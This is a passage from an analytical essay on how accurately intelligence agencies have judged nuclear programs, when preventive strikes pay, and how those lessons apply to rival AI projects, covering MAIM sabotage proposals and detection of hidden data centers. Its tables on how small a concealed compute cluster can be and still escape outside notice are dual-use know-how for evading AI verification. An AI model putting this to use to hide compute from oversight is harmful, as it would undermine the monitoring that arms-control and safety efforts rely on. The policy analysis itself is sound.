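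Montgomery and Mount blame policy more than anything else. For example, American warnings about North Korea became more alarming as relations worsened in the early 2000s. Koch's profile called the American claim that North Korea had a uranium enrichment program "dubious", but North Korea revealed its centrifuges not long afterward, in 2010. The centrifuges do not prove the program was as advanced in 2002 as the agencies had thought, but they make the case harder to score as an overestimate, and so a weaker example than it seemed at the time.

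Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, a political science website, reports nearly the opposite pattern. He compared how American, British, West German and East German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. The American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. At that ratio, an agency that made nine errors in 100 estimates would have made about eight underestimates and one overestimate.

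Bollfrass found that agencies did worse on large and complicated programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for it. They also did worse on programs that relied on imports, which is surprising because foreign purchases should be easier to trace. They did better on countries under strict IAEA inspection. Formal commitments also helped, since analysts could infer which options a government wanted to keep from the restrictions it refused to accept.

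Several agencies can underestimate the same program, as they did with Israel's. The United States discovered the secret nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had decided to give itself the option of a bomb. The German agencies did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, which draws on Bollfrass's research. In 1974 West German intelligence could tell the chancellor only that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970. In 1985 it still had no proof that Israel had weapons. East Germany's secret police relied partly on contacts in the West German government, so they could easily repeat its errors. A scorer who counts each agency's estimates separately will record many underestimates from what was largely one successful deception.

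Critics have also long faulted US agencies for overpredicting how many countries would get the bomb. They argue that analysts focused on what countries could build, which favors overestimates because far more countries have been able to build nuclear weapons than have wanted them. The gloomy forecasts also helped American officials argue for stronger measures against proliferation, and such measures make the forecasts harder to score. If the United States forecasts that an ally will seek a bomb and then talks it out of doing so, the forecast counts as a false positive even though it may have been correct when the agencies made it.

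### How good are forecasts on other subjects?

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), the largest study of real intelligence forecasts, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal version of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Two experts from outside the analysts' division then coded what had happened.

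Mandel and Barnes, using much the same rule as Miller, found that 94 percent of the Canadian forecasts were correct. That would mean a likelihood ratio of about 16 if misses and false alarms were equally common. They also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.074, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

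Their main fault was underconfidence. For instance, the best simple correction to a 75 percent forecast was to read it as 90 percent. They were especially cautious on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who have to defend every forecast to skeptical managers learn not to overstate. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of such work in Canada and confirms both the accuracy and the underconfidence, but adds that accuracy drops substantially when readers have to decide for themselves what a word like "likely" means.

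American results are less encouraging. Stastny and Lehner scored 99 forecasts in US intelligence reports and found them poorly calibrated, with too much confidence on some subjects and too little on others. The reports did not give numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner asked readers to estimate the probability each report implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a critique of their study, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions, so some of the errors may have come from the readers rather than the reports.

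Officials who use intelligence seem to be much worse calibrated than the Canadian analysts who write it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, about three quarters of them serving officers. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true, for example that NATO members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

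Friedman also found a bias toward false positives. For example, he asked some participants to estimate the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110 percent and exceeded 100 percent on 244. Merely asking officials whether something was true apparently made them somewhat too ready to believe it.

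These were quick answers to a survey, and officials would think harder before a real decision. A two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. But both scores are worse than the 0.25 participants would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

### Why do the accuracy figures conflict?

Researchers disagree partly because they count cases differently. In Miller's data, the agencies were right in 78 percent of their judgments, but his appendix, which breaks the results down by country, shows that they were wrong at least once about 15 of the 34 countries listed. Montgomery and Mount counted countries, so years of correct judgments about a program followed by a bad exaggeration could count as one overestimate.

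Miller also scored estimates of countries' intentions, while Montgomery and Mount scored estimates of their capabilities. An agency can wrongly expect Belgium to want a bomb and also underestimate Israel's progress toward one. Montgomery and Mount examined only countries that they thought had sought nuclear weapons, so they could find exaggerated programs but could not measure how often the agencies suspected a country that had no program.

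Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement between Bollfrass and Montgomery, because they judge North Korea itself differently. Montgomery scored it as an overestimate, while Bollfrass, writing several years and several nuclear tests later, said US agencies had underestimated its ability. The agencies may have overestimated North Korea in one decade and underestimated it in another, or the later evidence may have changed which answer looks right.

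Timing also helps reconcile Miller's results with Bollfrass's. In Miller's data, the agencies made 18 false positives and 4 false negatives in 1957–58, but 8 false positives and 13 false negatives in 1960–66. Both studies suggest that in the 1960s the agencies were more likely to miss proliferation than to falsely report it, though Miller's ratio is far below ten to one.

Easy cases can make any agency look good. US agencies were right in all 13 of their judgments about eight communist countries in eastern Europe, most of which Moscow would never have allowed to build a bomb. Many of the Canadian forecasts may have been similarly safe, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. (Mandel and Barnes reply that the analysts were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so easy questions cannot be the main reason for the underconfidence.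 That does not answer the worry about the 94 percent.)

Likelihood ratios do not depend on the base rate in the way that simple accuracy does, but they do depend on how hard the harmless cases are to recognize. Suppose someone added 100 correct predictions of restraint, about countries that nobody seriously suspected, to the 1957–58 record. The share of correct judgments would rise from 49 to 85 percent. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.1 to 5.4, because false alarms would make up 18 of 125 harmless cases instead of 18 of 25. The agencies would still be no better at judging the countries that worried them.

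This could explain part of the later ratio of 9.6, since the agencies made 105 predictions of restraint in 1960–66 and only 11 in 1957–58. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the share of correct judgments still rose by about 43 percentage points when Miller compared each country only with itself.

Eight countries account for about 60 percent of Miller's judgments. West Germany and Japan have 20 each, while South Korea has one, which was wrong. This repetition is a related problem because if the agencies held the same view of Japan for several years, that view would count several times, whether it was right or wrong.

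Some estimates cannot be scored. Miller set aside 54 of his original 253 judgments (21 percent) because words like "could" or "possibly" made them untestable. If all 54 had misled their readers, the agencies' record would fall from 78 to 62 percent, and if all had been helpful, it would rise to 83 percent. The proportion of vague judgments did not grow over time, so vagueness does not explain why the 1960s look better. Mandel and Barnes excluded a larger share, 35 percent of the 2,315 forecasts that did not depend on some other event, mostly because those forecasts lacked a number or had no clear outcome. When they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent guesses, the Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.097.

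Scholars disagree about which countries sought the bomb and when. Using another researcher's list slightly lowers the share of intelligence judgments that Miller counts as correct, to 75 percent overall and 83 percent for 1960–66. The drop is too small to change his main result.

Miller's study is the most useful of these for judging how far to trust a warning about a rival's program, because it includes countries that never sought a bomb and reports correct warnings, false alarms, missed programs and correct judgments that no program existed. The Canadian study is larger and cleaner, but its analysts mostly forecast ordinary politics over a year or less and did not have to find a program that a government was hiding.

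### Which judgments were right when states attacked?

None of these studies scored the beliefs behind actual attacks. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which draws on a dataset he built with Sarah Kreps, lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The list includes the raids on Norway's heavy water, Osirak and al-Kibar. It omits al-Shifa, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, none of which was a military strike on a nuclear site, and it predates the recent wars with Iran.

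The list also includes the American bombing of Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. This lesser-known case is useful because Iraq certainly had a weapons program at the time. Some sites escaped damage because the United States did not know about them.

The table sorts nine attacks by the four judgments attackers have to make. "Existence" refers to the existence of a weapons program, so Iran's enrichment plants, whose existence nobody disputes, are not enough for a rating of "right".

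| Attack | Existence | Maturity | Intention | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | Wrong | Too high | Wrong | No bomb program to delay |
| Osirak, 1981 | Mostly wrong | Too high | Partly right | Probably too high |
| Iraq's nuclear sites, 1991 | Right | Too low | Right | Limited by unknown sites |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | Probably wrong | Nothing to measure | Probably wrong | Nothing to delay |
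| Iraq, 2003 | Wrong | Too high | Unsettled | Nothing to delay |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Unproven, though the reactor was real | Unproven | Probably right | Probably right |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Unsettled | Right about enrichment | Unsettled | Probably too high |
| Iran, June 2025 | Unsettled | Right about uranium | Unsettled | Mostly too high |
| Iran, 2026 | Unsettled | Right about uranium | Unsettled | Little gained, by US estimates |

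The attackers were wrong or probably wrong about whether a weapons program existed in four of the nine cases and clearly right in one. The other four are unresolved. The share of errors would be 44 percent if all four were real weapons programs and 89 percent if none were.

Several of these entries, and the choice of rows, are matters of judgment. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq to weaken its weapons programs, most of which had already ended. Adding that attack would bring the count to five errors in ten. Fuhrmann also lists an American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 and credits it with significantly curtailing Iraq's work with calutrons. But that work had apparently ended in 1991, so there was probably little left to curtail. Other attacks on his list reveal little about intelligence. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished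 power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

Even if the nine attacks were a random and independent sample, four errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. They were neither, because three hit Iraq, three hit Iran, and the Allies attacked Norway during a world war.

The attacks that governments considered but did not carry out look quite different, because all six targets had a real program and either already had nuclear weapons or built them later. Fuhrmann describes Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, Soviet interest in striking South Africa in the 1970s, and Indian and Pakistani plans against each other in the 1980s. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. These cases don't establish that governments hold back when they are right, since some of the targets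 could have hit back hard, and historians are more likely to remember a plan to stop a bomb if the bomb later appeared. But a count of only the sites that states bombed would miss six cases in which the suspicion was correct.

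## How sure would a state have to be before striking?

In four of the nine attacks compared above, the attackers were wrong, or probably wrong, about whether a weapons program existed. They may still have reasoned well, because a state that fears a terrible loss can have good reason to strike even if it thinks the threat is probably not real.

### A simple threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, *s* the chance that a strike prevents that loss, and *C* the cost of striking. A state that holds back expects to lose *pL*. A state that strikes pays *C* whether or not the threat was real, and also loses *L* if the threat was real and the strike fails. It therefore expects to lose *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Striking is the better choice when

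*p* > *C* / (*sL*).

If *L* is 10, *s* is 0.5 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 20 percent. Suppose a well-calibrated state strikes five times, each time exactly 20 percent sure. On average, four of the five strikes will be mistaken. The other, aimed at a real threat, has a 50 percent chance of preventing a loss of 10, for an expected benefit of 5. That equals the total of *C* over the five strikes, so the state breaks even on average.

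Strikes based on stronger evidence would be mistaken less often, so 80 percent is the worst case for a calibrated state. Actual officials are less well calibrated. In Friedman's surveys, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they said they were certain.

The threshold rises if the rival might retaliate. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, argues that the danger of unintended escalation preserves the nuclear peace, because any conventional fight between nuclear states could turn into a nuclear exchange by accident. An attacker therefore has to count a small chance of an enormous loss. A 10 percent chance of losing 20 to retaliation adds 2 to *C* and raises the threshold to 60 percent.

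If a strike only delays the rival, and the delay averts a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises from 20 to 80 percent. A strike can also create a threat where there was none, as Israel's raid on Osirak largely did. If *B* is the added loss from provoking a rival that had no program, the threshold becomes (*C* + *B*) / (*sL* + *B*).

| Change to the starting case | Threshold | Strikes at the threshold that are mistaken |
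|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| 10% chance of retaliation costing 20 | 60% | 40% |
| Strike averts only a quarter of the loss | 80% | 20% |
| Both retaliation and mere delay | Striking never pays | |
| Striking a harmless rival provokes a loss of 2 | 43% | 57% |
| Loss of 100 instead of 10 | 2% | 98% |
| Sabotage that costs 0.1 and works 20% of the time | 5% | 95% |

The last two rows matter most for AI. Leaders who think a rival's success would end their country's independence could justify attacking on very little evidence. Cheap sabotage also requires little evidence, so a state that follows this rule would sabotage many more harmless projects than it would bomb.

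### Why strikes select for overestimates

Suppose a rival is really ten years from a weapon. Five analysts estimate the time independently, and their errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of three years. Their average estimate will tend to be about right. But the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution falls, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the shortest estimate will average 10 − 1.16 × 3, or about 6.5 years, even though no analyst is biased.

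A leader who acts on the most alarming estimate will make this error routinely, and the error grows with the number of analysts. The shortest of ten estimates would average about 5.4 years. A single analyst has about a 5 percent chance of reporting five years or less, but the chance that at least one of five will do so is 22 percent. A similar error occurs when a government reassesses a rival every year and strikes the first time the estimate falls below some limit, or when several allies watch the same rival and the most frightened one attacks. In June 2025 Israel had a shorter estimate of Iran's time to a bomb than the United States did, and Israel attacked first. That fits the pattern, though Israel also had more to fear from an Iranian bomb and may have had better sources.

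Real analysts share sources, which makes their estimates less spread out. If half of the variance in the example came from errors common to all five, the shortest estimate would average about 7.5 years instead of 6.5. But averaging the estimates would no longer remove most of the error, because a shared source can mislead all the analysts who trust it, as Curveball did.

Leaders should give the shortest estimate extra weight when the estimates cover different routes to a weapon, as the American industrialists' estimates did in 1945. When analysts disagree about the same evidence, leaders should expect the shortest estimate to be too short.

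### When a rival can arm in secret

The simple rule treats *p* as fixed, but a rival that knows it might be attacked can decide not to arm. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model this as a game between two states. One decides whether to pay for new military capabilities. The other detects the investment with some probability, then either attacks or makes a peaceful offer before the new capabilities are ready.

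Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the investment is always visible, because the rival knows that arming would bring an attack. If the investment is hard to see, then in equilibrium the rival arms some of the time, and the other state sometimes attacks without having detected anything. If the rival never armed, the other state would have no reason to attack, and the rival would then be tempted to arm in secret. Arming every time would be pointless, because the rival would always be attacked.

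Their formulas give exact rates. Suppose arming costs the rival 1 unit and would shift 4 units of benefit from the other state to the rival, and a preventive war costs the attacker 2 units.

| Chance of detecting arming | Chance that the rival arms | Chance of preventive war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
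| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | |

Better detection makes war less likely and lowers the share of wars that are mistaken. But until detection is good enough to deter arming altogether, improving it also makes the rival more likely to arm, because a state with good sources is less suspicious when it sees nothing, and so less likely to attack a rival that is arming undetected.

In each of the first three rows, an attacker that has detected nothing puts the probability that its rival is arming at 50 percent, so half of the attacks made without any detection are mistaken. That 50 percent is the threshold from the simple rule, a cost of 2 divided by a benefit of 4.

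In a longer version of the game, an attack stops the rival from arming for only a limited number of periods. In equilibrium, the longer an attack's effect lasts, the larger the share of wars that are mistaken, because a state can justify attacking at a lower probability that the rival is arming. A generous enough concession could persuade the rival not to arm, but the other state might then prefer to disarm it by war and concede nothing.

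The model leaves out false positives, the kind of error that mattered most in Iraq. Its states can fail to detect arming, but they never receive false evidence of it, as American analysts did with the aluminum tubes and Curveball's reports. Adding false evidence to the model would create a second source of mistaken wars.

### When a program advances out of sight

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a rival that is already working on a bomb. The program has two stages and may advance in any period. The watching state sometimes learns which stage the program has reached. It attacks at once if it learns that the program is in the second stage, and relaxes if it learns that the program is still in the first. If it learns nothing, it grows more suspicious, and after enough periods without news it attacks anyway.

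For example, suppose the program has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the second stage, and from there a 10 percent chance each year of producing a bomb. After one year without news, the watching state should think there is an 18 percent chance that the program is in the second stage. That chance rises to 32 percent after two years, 43 percent after three, and 52 percent after four. A state willing to attack at 50 percent would strike after four years, and in 48 percent of such cases the program would still be in the first stage.

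Suspicion can stop short of certainty if the first stage takes longer than the second. For example, if the chance of success each year is 10 percent in the first stage and 20 percent in the second, suspicion levels off at 44 percent. By then, a program that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a bomb.

Bas and Coe call an attack on a first-stage program a "mistaken" war, even though the program is real and the attacker has only overestimated its maturity. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a mistaken war is an attack on a rival that is not arming at all. The two models also differ on the effects of intelligence, because Bas and Coe's rival keeps working on the bomb unless it gets a deal, whereas Debs and Monteiro's can be deterred from starting. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring generally makes mistaken wars less likely but war as a whole more likely, because the monitoring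 state catches more programs in the second stage.

In Bas and Coe's model, slowing a rival's program through sabotage can make the rival more likely to get a bomb. The watching state responds to a large slowdown by waiting longer before it attacks, and the extra time can more than make up for the slower work. In later work, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to reach a deal when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. Late deals have to be more generous, so a rival that expects one will turn down an early deal.

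The historical evidence only moderately supports the main prediction, that states wait to attack until a program seems close to success. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes Bas and Coe's data on 219 cases. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when intelligence put success less than four years away than when it did not. The chance of an actual attack was about 6 percent in the first group and 1.9 percent in the second, so states usually held back even when they thought a rival was close. At those rates, 219 cases would include at most 13 attacks, so the difference in actual attacks depends on very few events.

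Two of the best-known attacks do not fit the prediction. In their appendix, Bas and Coe rate Iraq's program before the Osirak raid and Syria's before the al-Kibar raid as far from success, because neither country had finished a reactor. Israel had another reason not to wait in Iraq, since striking Osirak would have had much worse consequences once the reactor was running. A state may have to decide while *C* is still low, long before it can tell how far the program will get.

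### A model in which waiting is dangerous

A state that fears a rival's AI could also try to win the race instead of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the cognitive work humans do. The first to deploy gets a prize worth *V* if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a disaster with damage *D*. Deploying costs *I*, and in the simplest case the loser gets nothing.

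The leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. Both bear the same expected loss from disaster, so each state prefers to lead if *V* is more than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected value only if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With π = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, each state rushes to deploy an AGI that it expects to do more harm than good if the prize is worth between 2 and 22. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as *D* increases.

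Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state can avoid that war by not striking first, so striking becomes less attractive the more destructive the war would be. The same is true of bombing an AI lab, because the attacker can avoid retaliation by not attacking. Fear of losing may therefore make states careless with their own AI more than it makes them attack another state's.

The size of the disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If there is any doubt about that, a bigger disaster does discourage racing. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q*, and nothing happens if neither state deploys. A state should then rush only if *q* is more than 1 − (π*V* − *I*)/((1 − π)*D*). With a prize of 10 and the other numbers unchanged, it would have to be at least 60 percent sure that its rival would deploy. If the disaster's harm were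 100 instead of 20, the state would have to be 92 percent sure.

Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger of misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. To know which model applies, a government would have to judge from intelligence whether its rival is already racing. If it wrongly concluded that the rival was, it could start a race itself, much as a mistaken belief about Germany started the Manhattan Project.

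In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and this reason grows with the size of the disaster. Both states can believe their own AGI would be safer, but at least one must be wrong.

### Would a nuclear-armed state attack an AI project?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt it that match the terms of the simple rule. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep *p* low. Cyberattacks or strikes on data centers might not stop a program, which would keep *s* low. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which makes *C* very high. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless.

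They also allow that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. They suggest that the early stages of this self-improvement may already have begun, since AI agents now do much of the engineering that produces new AI. Their first reason for doubt could therefore weaken quickly. The other two reasons would remain, but a large enough *L* could outweigh them.

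Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a strike is more plausible. They argue that an American superintelligence project would be hard to hide from China, which might try to steal the results, and that the project could provoke military intervention if theft proved impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, have a related worry about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. If labs became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

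Under the simple rule, better security would lead to fewer attacks on harmless projects, because a state would have to be much surer to launch a missile strike than to carry out sabotage. But any mistaken attacks that still happened would be far more destructive.

### Can a state show that it is not a threat?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. To justify a preventive attack, a rival would have to believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. A rival that doubts any of these should consider the threat less likely to be real.

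Suppose a rival gives each of these three claims a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It would then put the chance of a real threat at 12.5 percent. If American reassurance lowered the third probability to 25 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 6 percent, which would prevent an attack if the rival's threshold were 10 percent. The same reassurance would fail with a rival that was already certain of the first two claims, because the overall chance would still be 25 percent. The reassurance might need to last only a few years if the rival expected to catch up.

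Reassuring rivals about how a government would use powerful AI is harder than making an ordinary diplomatic promise credible. A government's present behavior reveals little about what it would do with overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims may change. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help much, since an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready. Public promises can work better because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation.

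Patell and Guest see more promise in measures whose burden on a state depends on its later conduct. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. They recommend combining several measures because none is likely to be enough alone.

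A promise from the American government might also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. A rival that makes this connection could feel threatened by a company's AI even if the government was not involved.

A government could best reassure a rival by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, which would make the threat impossible. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee such refusals, and even harmless-looking research by AI could lead to new weapons. The rival would also need to verify that no other powerful systems existed in secret. A government would struggle to prove that it had no hidden data center, just as Saddam struggled to prove that he had disarmed.

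## How much of a foreign AI project can be seen from outside?

A government that fears a rival's AI project has to find it and judge how far along it is before it succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on governments being able to do this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because each can spy on and sabotage the others' projects fairly easily.

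### What governments would have to notice

Under MAIM, any state that tries to get superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to interfere. They would start with spying and covert sabotage like Stuxnet, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a lab could fit ten years of development into one.

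Intelligence would also go out of date much faster. If a lab worked at ten times its usual pace, an agency whose picture of it was six months old would have missed the equivalent of five years of progress.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would notice a superintelligence project in time, mainly because the equipment is so large. It expects a project in the American desert to be "easily observed by satellite", and undeclared data centers to be easy to spot too. It also describes security at most AI companies as so weak that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat program would let spies in. To keep states from attacking data centers that only serve ordinary customers, it recommends inspections. AI systems might eventually carry these out and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model.

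### Would they notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that outside monitoring would work. Chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently demonstrated. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report. At least a dozen American labs are developing leading models, many at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. And spying can provoke a rival, which cannot easily tell whether the spies want to monitor its work or steal it.

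Arnold gives an example of each kind of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late. The number of labs seems the least serious of his worries, because few labs can afford the billions of dollars of hardware that leading models require.

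Other critics doubt that MAIM would work even with good intelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, argued that a threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack. They also warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), questioned whether either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other. David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond.

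Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put numbers on the argument, taking China as the state that feels threatened. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gave a 60 percent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent, though these are one researcher's rough guesses. Delaney also thinks China could follow American work accurately through espionage and still fail to predict what the technology would do.

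Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and that inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce the danger. They say that, in most projections, AI systems that improve AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think vague red lines can deter, and they point out that nobody has tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack that took down its power grid.

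Their point about races in general is fair, but in making it they concede that governments may see poorly, and MAIM would still have governments act on what they see. They argue less convincingly that a rival would confirm its "belligerent intentions" if it protected its project against sabotage and refused to negotiate. A state under threat of sabotage has good reason to protect its data centers whatever it is doing in them.

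### Chips, power and buildings

The best public figures on hidden computing capacity come from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how much capacity could go unnoticed.

| What Epoch could establish | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Which company owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
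| That they are in China, but not the owner | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Neither, though some belong to known smaller companies | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Which large data center houses them (overlaps with the rows above) | About 3 million | 15% |

Outsiders know who owns most of the chips but have publicly matched only about one in seven to a building. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find many more.

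Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since it assumes every missing chip is in one place. The practical limit is much lower because of the power such a cluster would need. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (10,000 H100-equivalents) draws about 10 megawatts, so a site with a million would need about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

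| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Power | Could outsiders miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Unlikely, but they cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually not, unless somebody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Easily |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost certainly |

The limit of 10,000 is based on a single open-source study of satellite images. Its classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, with sharper images and sources on the ground.

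How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model would need. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each H100-equivalent chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a site with 10,000 of these chips would pass the lowest limit in three days but need about eight years to reach the highest. A site with 100,000 would reach the highest in under ten months.

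Analysts can also mistake an innocent site for a secret one. One estimate, probably an undercount, is that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which use an average of 75 megawatts each and also run day and night. As a made-up example, suppose that one of 1,000 such sites is a secret AI project, and that analysts always recognize it but wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. They would raise about 51 alarms, of which 50 would be false.

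Finding a data center also does not reveal its purpose. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and any country with a large AI industry will build big data centers whether or not it is racing. Analysts could learn more from a shortage of chips, because a country with few of them would find it hard to race.

### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older inspection system, which concentrated on sites that states declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear facilities. Others exposed the weapons programs involved, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. After Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system.

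The stronger version has no known major failures, but it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Even catching three out of three would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29 percent, and nobody can count violations that are still secret.

IAEA inspectors usually investigate a suspicious site after a national intelligence agency tips them off, rather than finding it themselves. Insiders often matter more than satellites. At al-Kibar, photographs from inside the building revealed what satellite images had not. Whistleblowers could expose a secret AI project in the same way, and governments could pay them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests copying the US program that rewards people for reporting securities fraud and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

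AI chips are in one respect easier to monitor than uranium, because so few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. Tracking would also work better when training runs are spread over many sites. But it requires cooperation from the countries under suspicion, and inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold.

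The IAEA can also assume that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb will stay roughly the same. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI ability, so a cluster too small to worry about today might be a concern in a few years.

According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of the debris that revealed the first Soviet bomb, and people may take a long time to agree that it has arrived.

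### Staff, publications and released models

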